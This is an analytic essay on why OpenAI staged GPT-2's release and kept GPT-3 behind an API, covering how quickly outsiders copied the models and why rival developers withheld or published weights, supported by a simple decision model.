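Shevlane describes keeping GPT-3 behind an API as a strategy against misuse, but does not claim that OpenAI's leaders thought of it that way. It may have emerged mainly as a business strategy, with the protections against misuse "coming as a bonus". Robin seemed to share Shevlane's interpretation, but he did not know how many others at OpenAI did.

The commercial and safety motives are hard to separate because a company has to control who uses a model both to charge for it and to prevent misuse. But the two motives don't always call for the same behaviour.

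OpenAI's leaders had safety reasons for limiting releases before they had a product to justify. In October 2015, before the company had a name, Altman proposed to Musk a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A few months later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an email quoted by Fortune (2024) that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. In the same email he called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI therefore had both safety and self-interested motives from the beginning, though at that stage self-interest favoured openness.

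OpenAI also took steps that a company interested only in sales would probably have avoided. It reviewed applications before letting them go live, and refused uses that customers would have paid for. Cameron told Shevlane that staff held back the GPT-3 paper for some months out of concern about much more powerful future systems, although they feared that somebody else would publish first. OpenAI gave up revenue and risked being second to publish, so these steps are better evidence of its motives than a statement of intent. The evidence is imperfect, since a scandal over spam would also have been bad for business.

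A company interested only in safety would have had doubts about the API itself. OpenAI's researchers had tried not to attract attention with the GPT-3 paper, but the company now had a product to promote. In mid-July, nearly two months after the paper came out, early users began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working computer code, and Shevlane found that interest on Google and Twitter then rose sharply. People who worry about a race to build more powerful systems regard such publicity as a danger in itself. Several safety researchers left OpenAI late that year to start their own organisation. They didn't criticise the company in public, but onlookers inferred that they objected to its commercial incentives, usually citing the API.

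The GPT-3 paper described eight models, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. OpenAI could have begun another staged release with that model at very little risk, because the public already had a GPT-2 twelve times larger. OpenAI's arguments about danger and running costs did not apply to a model that small. But the company was selling access to several sizes of GPT-3, with the weaker ones at lower prices, so a staged release would have started by giving away its cheapest products.

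Nobody at OpenAI seems to have explained why it withheld the small models. The reason may be that they were not very interesting and preparing a release takes work. Still, the commercial motive explains why OpenAI withheld all eight models, whereas fear of misuse explains only why it withheld the larger ones.

Willison (2026) quotes an email of 1 October 2022, also made public through Musk's lawsuit, in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he would like to release a language model of about GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI or someone else did, because this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new competitors to raise money. This doesn't prove that the earlier fear of misuse was insincere, since OpenAI had by then watched people use GPT-3 for two years and may reasonably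 have become less worried. But that would have been the natural time to say so and publish the weights for that reason, as it had with GPT-2, and the reasons Altman gives in the quoted passage are about competitors. OpenAI did not publish such a model until 2025.

Concern about misuse probably explains much of how OpenAI ran the API, including the slow start and the reviews. Commercial interest better explains why OpenAI never released the weights. A developer motivated only by safety would have had a reason to reconsider after two years of mostly tolerable experience. OpenAI had less and less reason to do so, because its customers and Microsoft had come to depend on the weights staying private.

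### How far the explanation reaches

The same explanation fits some smaller companies. Cohere, in Canada, and AI21 Labs, in Israel, both began selling access to their large language models through APIs in 2021. Neither had billions from a large partner to spend, and both needed customers. A staged release would have ended with them giving away the models they were trying to sell access to.

It does not explain developers that published their weights anyway. EleutherAI had no API business to protect, and Meta was willing to let anyone download most sizes of OPT and Llama 2. They had already given up the chance to charge for those models, so waiting a few months between sizes would not have cost them any sales. In the decision model, the advantage of staging over publishing at once is

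$$pq(H-V) - c,$$

and revenue does not appear in it at all. With the numbers above, the advantage is $2.25-1=1.25$. If the stages had only a 20% chance of revealing a danger, instead of 50%, it would be $0.9-1=-0.1$, and the developer should publish everything on the first day.

A developer that publishes at once may therefore think that the model is harmless, that the stages would reveal too little, or that it would lose too much by waiting. It may also be using a different $H$ from everyone else. The developer bears most of the losses from waiting, while most of the harm falls on other people. If it gives that harm only half its true weight, $H$ drops from 100 to 50, the advantage of staging falls to zero, and even a developer that cares about the danger has no reason to wait.

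## How quickly outsiders could copy the model

A staged release has to finish before outsiders can replicate the strongest model. If the developer discovers a danger partway through, it gains nothing by holding that model back when someone else has already published an equivalent.

The decision model can take this into account. Staging beat publishing at once there by $pq(H-V)-c$, the net harm it was expected to prevent less the cost of waiting. Let $r$ be the chance that somebody publishes a copy before the developer can act on what it learns. Holding back then prevents nothing, so the advantage shrinks to

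$$pq(1-r)(H-V)-c.$$

With the same invented numbers as before, this is $2.25(1-r)-1$, which is positive when $r$ is below about 56%. So a developer can be right to release its model in stages even if there is a substantial risk that someone will copy it.

### What a copy needs

Shevlane roughly summarizes a trained model as code plus data plus compute. In February 2019, OpenAI published part of GPT-2's code, including the network's structure, but withheld the training code. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who tried to copy GPT-2 that spring, told Shevlane that the published part was "basically 80% of what you need". He had to guess some of the rest. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his technical account of the project, he wrote that he was not sure how OpenAI had varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

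OpenAI also withheld the training text but described its source in the paper. The company had collected web pages that Reddit users linked to and other users voted up, and anyone could follow the same links.

Compute was harder to get. Shevlane estimates that renting enough to train the largest GPT-2 cost $25,000 to $50,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford but most students could not. Expertise was less of an obstacle. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results "within a month or two", and the first people to copy the model took about that long.

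### The copies of 2019

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, started work on a model called Grover in April 2019 and published a paper on it in late May. Grover came in similar sizes to GPT-2, but the team trained it on news articles so that it would write fake ones. A user could give it a headline and a web address, and it would write an article to match. This made it easier to steer than GPT-2, and it needed fewer attempts to produce something realistic. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

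The Grover team held back its largest model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but didn't guard it very closely. Researchers could get the weights by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers, who searched for their names on Google and told Shevlane that an academic address "maybe" helped. The team also published its training code and, in all sizes, a version of Grover that detects machine-written news. Shevlane wonders whether an attacker could have recovered the generator from the detector, which was adapted from it.

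Zellers disagreed with OpenAI about the source of the danger. He thought that researchers needed the strongest models to build defences, and that his detector was a good enough defence for the time being. He held back the largest version of his model mainly because other researchers were worried and he didn't want to annoy them. His team published it in September 2019, before OpenAI had released its own largest model, reasoning that similar models were already available.

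Leahy announced his copy in June. He had spent about 200 hours on it and had never used this type of network before. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Google donated the compute, which he valued at about $43,000, and he spent €600 to €800 of his own money on preparing the data and running tests.

The copy had as many parameters as the full GPT-2 but was much worse. Researchers often compare language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text it has not seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ words, its perplexity is

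$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. Leahy reported these results in an *Addendum* to his posts, after OpenAI had helped him check them:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
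| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He had assumed it was good because he had used as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper closely. But his failure gave OpenAI little reassurance, because he believed the faults would be easy to fix, and Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy could have done far better with another month and more money for data.

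By then Leahy had talked to OpenAI. He had emailed the company when he published his first post, and by the next day he was on a call with its head of policy, Jack Clark, and some of the GPT-2 researchers. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had said in public and gave examples from Russian disinformation. Leahy became more worried but still leaned towards publishing.

A researcher named Buck, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then made a different argument. He said that releasing GPT-2 probably wouldn't do much harm, but that the important question was whether AI researchers would get used to letting one another take time over releases before someone built a really dangerous system. Leahy agreed at once. He didn't want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, and on 13 June, a week after his first post, he announced that he would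 not release the weights (Leahy, 2019).

OpenAI had justified its decision mainly by fear of misuse, which did not persuade Leahy even when Clark explained it to him in detail. The argument about practising for later systems, which "Cameron" also gave Shevlane as a motive, persuaded him straight away. OpenAI might have had more cooperation if it had led with that argument. (Leahy is only one person, though, and he already admired the Berkeley institute.)

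Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later wrote that Leahy had "independently replicated" the full GPT-2 and withheld it to help establish norms for responsible release. Lawfare was right about his reasons, but his model did not match GPT-2, so withholding it kept much less from the public than withholding a working copy would have. Leahy thought, though, that someone might save compute by using it as the starting point for a better model.

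The first successful copy that anyone could download came from Brown University on 22 August 2019. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students with no experience of language modelling, had adapted Grover's training code and kept most of its settings. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Shevlane describes the results as generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 but better than those of the second largest, which OpenAI had published two days earlier.

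The students also had to rebuild the training text. They took the links from a public archive of Reddit posts, removed Wikipedia because several tests draw on it, kept only English, and threw out near-duplicates and very short documents. They then converted the text into a form the network could process, using software that OpenAI had released with the small GPT-2. The first stage of a staged release may therefore help outsiders build the larger models before the developer releases them.

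The OpenGPT-2 project used about $500,000 worth of compute to train ten models, but the first turned out to be the best. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training one model at about $50,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month and skip experiments could train one for under $10,000.

The post claims that an "overwhelming number" of people could do the same. One commenter replied that this was true of anyone with a spare $500,000, and the students soon removed that figure because they thought it gave the wrong impression. But the commenter had a point, because the two students, both beginners, had shown they could copy GPT-2 with free use of a very expensive machine, which a spammer couldn't count on getting. Because they published the result, however, a spammer no longer needed such a machine.

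### Why Google gave away the computing power

Both student projects ran on compute from Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that gives researchers free use of Google's TPU processors. The Grover team also thanked Google for help and credits. Google was thus funding much of the work that shortened the time before outsiders could copy GPT-2, although its own researchers were withholding some of their language models because of the risks.

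Leahy had mostly given up when the programme's staff asked him for feedback on the hardware. He told them he was trying to copy GPT-2 and needed a much larger machine, and they offered him one. He suspected somebody there found it funny and wanted to see what would happen.

Gokaslan's explanation is commercial, and Shevlane finds it more convincing. Programmers have to write a large model's training code for a particular kind of processor. For a while in 2019, training a model like GPT-2 took much less code on Google's processors than on those of its rival NVIDIA. Papers based on such models advertised this advantage, and companies that wanted to build on the work would find it easiest to rent the same processors. NVIDIA responded that August with Megatron, free code for training even larger models on its hardware.

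Google's staff worried about how this looked. According to Gokaslan, they asked him and Cohen to release their model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. *OpenGPT-2* thanks Google for the compute and adds that providing it did not mean Google endorsed the students' views.

The dispute continued after GPT-3. In March 2021 Clark, who had left OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter that Google was promoting responsible AI while helping outsiders release models with real ethical problems, and that it could do so without saying whether it approved. One of the outsiders copying the model replied that the head of the programme knew exactly what they were doing.

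The price of training was a weaker barrier than it looked. OpenAI could reasonably expect it to keep most students out, but OpenAI had no control over a company that sold compute and gained from giving some away.

### Whether nine months was too long

The Brown students' copy appeared 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI published the full model 75 days after the copy, on day 264. Shevlane estimates that the window lasted four to seven months, depending on what counts as available. A stranger with a plausible email address might have got the largest Grover model in late May. The more cautious date is September, when the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2.

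OpenAI would have needed to average nine weeks between stages, instead of twelve and a half, to finish before the Brown students. That seems possible but tight. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report that accompanied the final stage, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) mention extensive negotiations with each research partner before it could receive the model. With shorter intervals, OpenAI might have finished first, but with even less research to guide its decisions.

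OpenAI also had to set its schedule without knowing when a copy would appear. When it released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August, it noted under the heading "Coordination is difficult, but possible" that nobody had yet published a full-size model, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later, the Brown students published one. They had sent technical questions to some of the GPT-2 researchers and received no answer, and they never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy staff.

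If group $i$ needs time $t_i$ to train a copy and then waits for a time $d_i$ before publishing it, the length of the window is

$$W=\min_i\,(t_i+d_i).$$

By August several groups had finished training their copies, and only their decision to wait kept a copy from becoming public until one group released its own. The length of such a delay is very hard to predict because it depends on the group least willing to wait, which the developer may never have heard of.

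Copying still did only limited damage to OpenAI's experiment, because three of the four stages came before the first open copy. For those six months, OpenAI's decisions about what to release still had an effect. In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

### The longer wait for GPT-3

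OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and training code too, so it is a useful test of how much scale matters. "Robin", of OpenAI's policy team, told Shevlane that training the model had cost millions of dollars. Leahy was again among those trying to copy it, this time as a leading member of the volunteer collective EleutherAI. He now wanted to publish, because he thought researchers had to understand how such models work before riskier ones arrived.

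A model the size of GPT-2 generally fit on one graphics processor, but the people copying GPT-3 had to split the model across many machines and keep them synchronized. Leahy said he could never have done this alone, though "10 hackers in a cave" had found it surprisingly manageable.

EleutherAI had more trouble finding the processors. Google's programme supported the group at first but couldn't provide enough machines for long enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a model of GPT-3's size. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered a deal. EleutherAI would test hardware and work out what the training required, CoreWeave would buy the hardware, and EleutherAI could use it to train a model and give the model away. In April 2021 Leahy told Shevlane that CoreWeave had ordered hundreds of processors but they weren't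 arriving because of the worldwide chip shortage.

EleutherAI's largest model had 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and 20 billion in February 2022. GPT-3, by then almost two years old, was still nearly nine times larger.

OpenAI's secrecy probably caused only a small part of this delay. The GPT-3 paper included many of the training settings, and EleutherAI based its own on them because it lacked the resources to test alternatives at that scale. Having those settings may have saved it about two weeks. If OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have finished its largest model about two months sooner, and a ready-made dataset might have saved another month. Meta, which had more engineers, would have gained perhaps two weeks from the code when it built OPT. These estimates are rough (the two months could be anything from one to six), but the code and dataset together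 would account for only about three of the twenty months between the GPT-3 paper and EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI's volunteers, who mostly worked part-time, spent much of the remaining time finding processors and doing the engineering.

Open weights of GPT-3's approximate size appeared in July 2022, when BigScience, an international research collaboration, published a model called BLOOM. (Meta had begun sharing OPT-175B two months earlier, but only with researchers it approved.)

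| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Cost of training | $25,000–50,000 | Millions of dollars |
| An early outside model of similar scale | Grover, May 2019 | Huawei's PanGu, in Chinese, April 2021 |
| Similar weights open to anyone | August 2019 | July 2022 |
| Replication window | About 6 months | About 26 months |

The two windows aren't exactly comparable, since OpenGPT-2 came close to GPT-2 in quality, while BLOOM is compared mainly on size. But the windows differ so much in length that this hardly matters.

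EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argued that delay is no solution and that keeping the technology from particular people is "just infeasible". EleutherAI's own struggle to copy GPT-3 suggests that it is feasible, at least for a couple of years and for people without a great deal of money. But a company like Huawei could train such a model within a year, so withholding GPT-3 did little to keep the technology from large companies or governments.

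EleutherAI is right over a longer period, though a staged release needs a delay of only months. Training gets cheaper, and people who copy models leave tools behind. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that retrains the smallest GPT-2 in an hour and a half on eight processors. Karpathy estimated that a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 would cost about $2,000. The text that Gokaslan and Cohen collected for their copy also stayed in use longer than the copy did. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month.

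### Copying and the choice of an API

If OpenAI had begun a nine-month staged release of GPT-3 with the paper in May 2020, it would have finished in February 2021, a month before EleutherAI published its much smaller 2.7-billion-parameter model and 17 months before BLOOM. OpenAI could have doubled each interval and still finished before BLOOM. In the decision model, $r$ would have been close to zero, and staging would have kept nearly all of its advantage over publishing at once. The size of OpenAI's language models had made staging much more practical by the time the company gave it up.

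OpenAI's staff did not know in 2020 that their head start would last 26 months. Cameron described the head start that GPT-3's cost gave them as "tiny" and "a year, at best". That was quite accurate as a guess at when someone else could train a comparable model, but too pessimistic about when anyone could download one, because Huawei and several other developers kept their largest models private. Cameron made the remark after GPT-3 existed, so it is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI expected when it chose the API.

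Even if everyone at OpenAI had expected outsiders to take a year to copy the model, GPT-2's nine-month release schedule would have fitted within that time. Fast copying is also a problem for an API. Robin worried that an open model would let people get around OpenAI's rules, such as the ban on certain malicious uses or the requirement to keep a human involved. He also listed ways for OpenAI to stay competitive if that happened, such as a faster and more reliable service, fresher training data and newer versions of the model. These could keep customers paying, but would not stop a spammer with his own copy. An expected lead of one year therefore favoured the API over staging mainly for commercial reasons.

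In January 2021 OpenAI began releasing CLIP in stages, though outsiders needed far less compute to copy it than to copy GPT-3. This suggests that fast copying had not made OpenAI give up on staged release. Its staff may still have been discouraged, because they had put nine months of work into the GPT-2 release and seen two students undercut the last stage.

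## Competitors that published at once, and those that held back

The first people to copy GPT-2 were students and academics. Companies had more money and presumably more reason to hurry, but in 2019 and early 2020 several that trained equivalent models withheld the weights, and two announced that they were waiting for OpenAI. If all of these companies had published as soon as they could, staged release would have been pointless for OpenAI and for any developer that came after it.

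### Companies that followed OpenAI's schedule

Hugging Face, which made a chatbot at the time, trained its own version of GPT-2 shortly after the February announcement. The company was publicly committed to open source, but in May 2019 it wrote that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from it. The company also assumed that OpenAI would publish soon.

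AI21 Labs waited too, although it disagreed with OpenAI's reasons. It thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news relative to the benefits of better writing tools, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It followed OpenAI "for now" out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. Solaiman and colleagues noted that AI21's demo used a model about as large as the versions of GPT-2 and Grover that were already public.

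So a company could support OpenAI's staged release without sharing its fears. Waiting was a small sacrifice, since everyone expected OpenAI to finish within months. But both companies had based their decisions on OpenAI's schedule rather than on findings of their own, so they had no reason to keep waiting once OpenAI published the full model in November.

### Companies that published no weights

NVIDIA's Megatron, from August 2019, had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019) reported a perplexity of 10.8 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, where the previous best was 15.8. NVIDIA published the code for training and testing the model but not the weights. Cameron, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad press after OpenAI's warnings. Robin, also at OpenAI, thought that a seller of processors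 had less to gain from giving away a finished model than from helping others train their own. Shevlane could not interview the researchers who had built Megatron.

NVIDIA released the code for Megatron but withheld the model itself, so spammers could not use it. Within six months, Microsoft had used the code to help train Turing-NLG, which it announced in February 2020. Turing-NLG had 17 billion parameters, twice as many as Megatron.

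Microsoft let a small group of academics try Turing-NLG in a private demo. Its announcement, *Turing-NLG*, gives no reason for withholding the weights but mentions plans to use the model in Office and digital assistants. Cameron attributed the decision to worries about generated text, but a company that plans to build a model into its own products has another reason to withhold it. VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model* likened the private demo to the early days of GPT-2, although anyone could download and test the first GPT-2 release. The Register (2020) found Turing-NLG's scores hard to verify because Microsoft had not explained how it tested the model.

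Google came a little closer to a staged release with Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot it announced in January 2020. Google paid people to chat with Meena and judge whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79% on average, against 86% for a human. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, wrote that Google was not yet offering a public demo because of problems with safety and bias. They added that the company was weighing the risks of releasing the weights and might do so "in the coming months". Google did not publish a weaker version in the meantime. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) noted a year and a half after the announcement that researchers still did not have the model and had trouble reproducing Google's experiments.

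Facebook researchers and colleagues at Harvard trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model in June 2019 to study how to detect generated text, but did not release it. Microsoft published its chatbot DialoGPT without a small piece of code that users needed to generate text. Replacements were easy to find, and one of the DialoGPT researchers linked to some from the project's page.

Large companies could hold work back more easily than universities could. They reviewed papers before publication and could block them, and they employed lawyers, press officers and policy staff to look out for risks. Cameron was in touch with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A European PhD student told Shevlane that a company can say to its researchers, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". No one has that leverage over a whole scientific field. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference,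 the thousand or so accepted papers came from nearly 500 organisations, and more than half had only university authors.

Some in the industry tried to agree on a common practice. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other groups together, organised a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether company laboratories should check for malicious uses before publishing a paper. They did not reach agreement, but one senior guest left wanting to look into adding such a check to his laboratory's review.

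These companies were therefore not rushing to undercut OpenAI, but they did not copy its staged release either. Of the groups that built similar models that year, only the academic Grover team published smaller versions first and the largest one later. The companies that shared OpenAI's worry, or at least feared the publicity, mostly released no weights.

### Salesforce's reasons for publishing CTRL

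Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, in September 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) called it the largest language model yet released to the public.

CTRL was also easier to steer than GPT-2. During training, Salesforce put a label called a control code in front of each piece of text to show where it came from. A user could then supply a code to get text of that kind. Given the code for reviews and a rating of 1.0, CTRL generated a review that called a phone case flimsy. OpenAI had needed to fine-tune GPT-2 to get reviews with a chosen rating.

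Web addresses also worked as control codes, even invented ones. Keskar and colleagues made up CNN addresses for a story about a meeting between the US president and the British prime minister. CTRL named Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron when it contained 2014, and Trump and May when it contained 2018. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist, and Salesforce had dealt with part of that problem.

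Keskar and colleagues defended publication in a section titled "CTRL-ALT-DEL". They started from the principle that scientists should release complete results so that others can reproduce them. They also argued that scientists' voluntary moratoriums had a poor record with technologies that have many uses, so a developer should seek outside judgement instead of deciding alone to hold back. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* adds the computer-security argument that researchers can't guard against misuse without access to the tools.

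Before releasing CTRL, Salesforce had experts at the Partnership on AI and outside members of its own ethics council review the plan, and its researchers considered how people might abuse the model. It published the weights with a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force, and an email address where users could describe how they were using the model. It also planned to monitor how people used it.

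The weakness in Salesforce's approach was that it planned to monitor CTRL after publishing it, when any problems it found could change its next model but not this one. OpenAI staged GPT-2's release to gather such evidence while it could still withhold the larger models. The objection to moratoriums doesn't rule out staging, because Salesforce could have consulted the same experts and still published a smaller model first.

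CTRL did limited damage to OpenAI's plan, because the Brown students' copy had been online for weeks. Shevlane still describes Salesforce as defecting from the staged release, and notes that its researchers never contacted OpenAI's policy staff. In OpenAI's November report, Solaiman and colleagues treated the decision to publish CTRL more favorably, listing it as an early trial of the responsible publication practices that OpenAI was helping the Partnership on AI to develop.

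Google also released T5 all at once, publishing the weights of all five sizes in October 2019. The largest had 11 billion parameters. But Google had trained T5 to fill gaps in a text and to carry out set tasks such as translation, and the model needed further training before it could continue a passage as GPT-2 did. Its release therefore did little to spread the ability that worried OpenAI. Three months later Google withheld Meena, which could hold a conversation but was less than a quarter of the size of the largest T5, so the company evidently wasn't judging the risk by parameter count.

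### Two developers with the same model

The decision model can show how one developer's choice affects another's. Suppose A and B have equivalent models and both care about the public. With the same invented numbers as before, publishing at once is worth 5, and a completed staged release is worth 6.25 after the developer has paid 1 for the delay. If A stages while B publishes at once, A still pays for the delay but prevents no harm, so it gets 4. A developer that publishes while the other one waits also gains $a$, the advantage of being first. A's results are then as follows, and B's are the mirror image:

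| | B stages | B publishes at once |
|---|---|---|
| A stages | 6.25 | 4 |
| A publishes at once | $5+a$ | 5 |
| A publishes nothing | 7.25 | 5 |

Suppose first that A has decided to publish one way or the other. If $x$ is the chance that B will stage, A does better by staging when

$$x>\frac{1}{2.25-a}.$$

If being first is worth nothing, A should stage its release only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. If being first is worth 1, that threshold rises to 80%. Once $a$, the value of being first, is above 1.25, A should publish at once whatever it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so both publish at once and get 5 each, when they could have had 6.25 each by staging.

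The bottom row, where A publishes nothing, may explain why the large companies did not stage their releases. If B stages, the public gets the benefit of a careful release and B bears the burden. If B publishes at once, A avoids a useless delay. Publishing nothing therefore beats staging in both columns. It fails only if B also publishes nothing, because then the public gets no model and A's result is zero. This is the familiar problem of a job that everyone wants someone else to do. The argument assumes that the models are equivalent, since otherwise the public would lose something when A published nothing.

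Publicity also made it riskier for companies to publish weights. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" by talking so publicly about harm. But this did not make a staged release more attractive than keeping quiet, because a company that stages a release has to announce a danger and then answer for it at every stage.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI, published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* in July 2019, halfway through the GPT-2 release. They analysed the choice between cooperating and defecting more generally. They considered willingness to delay a release until it is known to be safe part of responsible development, and feared that companies racing each other would spend too little on such development.

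They identified five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, shown in the table as a higher $x$. Hugging Face's public promise to wait is a small example. Another is a bigger reward for cooperating. If A and B shared their findings and so raised the chance of spotting a danger from 50% to 70%, A would need only 32% confidence in B instead of 44% (with $a$ at zero). A third is a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone. Halving the loss from delay, perhaps with shorter intervals, would lower the 44% to 22%.

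The fourth is a smaller gain from defecting. Askell and colleagues point to pharmaceutical companies, which also profit from being early but don't compete to release the least tested drug. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. Similar penalties for publishing dangerous weights would reduce $a$, possibly below zero.

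The last is to make the outcome worse for everyone when everyone defects. That would do less here than it might elsewhere. If B publishes a model that causes a scandal, A suffers whether or not it has published too, unless people blame only the developers that published.

Cooperation also gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are five others (OpenAI knew of more by August 2019) who decide independently. All five have to wait, so A needs $x^5$ to exceed 44%, which requires each to be about 85% likely to wait. Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about developers who interact repeatedly, because they can reward restraint and retaliate against defection. That could work among a few companies that release a model every year, but not with a student who copies one model and never releases another.

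They also concede that it may not be clear whether a company is keeping to an agreement, and CTRL is a good example. Salesforce had consulted outsiders and planned for possible misuse, and probably didn't think it was breaking any agreement.

### Why later developers published quickly

The companies that later published the best-known open weights had much more to gain from being first than Salesforce did, because they wanted people to build on their models, and people mostly build on models that are available.

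In a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company released its models' weights. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its business. He wanted Llama to become an industry standard, partly because Apple's rules for phone apps had hurt Meta and he did not want it to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He also expected competition to stay so close that releasing any one model would not give away much of an advantage. Wanting to set a standard is a strong reason to release quickly, because developers who have built products around one model are reluctant to switch.

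DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put more weight on recruiting. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when a technology is changing fast. He said that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that openness helps attract them. He described openness as more a matter of culture than of commerce, though attracting good engineers also helps the business.

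Mistral, a French start-up founded in 2023, released its first model that September by posting a download link, which brought it attention it could hardly have bought. It later offered some of its larger models only to paying customers. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, also rents out computing power on a very large scale, so it can earn money when people rent its machines to run a free model. Google hoped for something similar when it gave students access to its processors in 2019.

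None of these benefits strictly requires a developer to publish everything on the first day. What makes waiting expensive is that models go out of date. Suppose demand for a model halves every $h$ months. A developer that waits $d$ months then loses this share of the use it would have had:

$$1-2^{-d/h}.$$

For a nine-month delay, like that of the full GPT-2, the loss is 23% if demand halves every two years, 41% if every year and 65% if every six months. Users would have the smaller versions in the meantime, which reduces the loss, but they could also use a competitor's larger model.

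Meta's own releases illustrate how quickly new models were appearing. If Meta had released LLaMA on GPT-2's schedule, the largest version would have come out in November 2023, four months after Llama 2.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

The same competition eventually affected OpenAI. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best model at reasoning. That month Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's lead had shrunk and that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would again release a language model with open weights.

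The timing suggests that DeepSeek prompted OpenAI's decision to release open weights, but people interviewed for *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) thought there were other reasons too. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at Databricks, did not consider the decision much of a reaction to DeepSeek. He thought that value was moving from models to the systems customers build around them, and that OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill if it ignored people who wanted open weights. An API could not serve a bank that wants to keep its customers' data on its own computers, for example, or a manufacturer that needs AI in machines with no internet connection.

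Altman also criticised Meta's licence, which barred services with more than 700 million monthly users from using Llama, and promised that OpenAI would not do "anything silly" like that. He had raised the idea of releasing an open model in an email to the board in October 2022, before DeepSeek's success, though DeepSeek probably made it more urgent.

OpenAI had trouble reconciling its decision to release an open model with its earlier warnings. In January it had stressed the need to protect the most capable American models from foreign competitors. By the end of March its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was arguing that open models would spread democratic AI around the world, while closed ones prevented misuse. Rao told Goldman that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides". He also predicted that its open model would be big, but not so big that it competed with the models OpenAI sold.

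OpenAI released two sizes of gpt-oss on the same day in August 2025, after testing them for misuse. It could have released the smaller one first and waited, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019. But it was trying to win back developers who had no reason to wait for the larger one, because they could already download models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.

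## The charge that staging was publicity

OpenAI avoided repeating an argument from 2019 by releasing both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day. Within days of the GPT-2 announcement, researchers had accused the company of withholding the model to get press coverage. Such an accusation could discourage any developer from trying staged release, even one with no API to protect and no rival close behind.

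### The complaints of February 2019

One day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2, described academic language researchers as mostly hostile in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He wrote that they thought GPT-2 was nothing special, so journalists should have ignored it, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to make it seem special.

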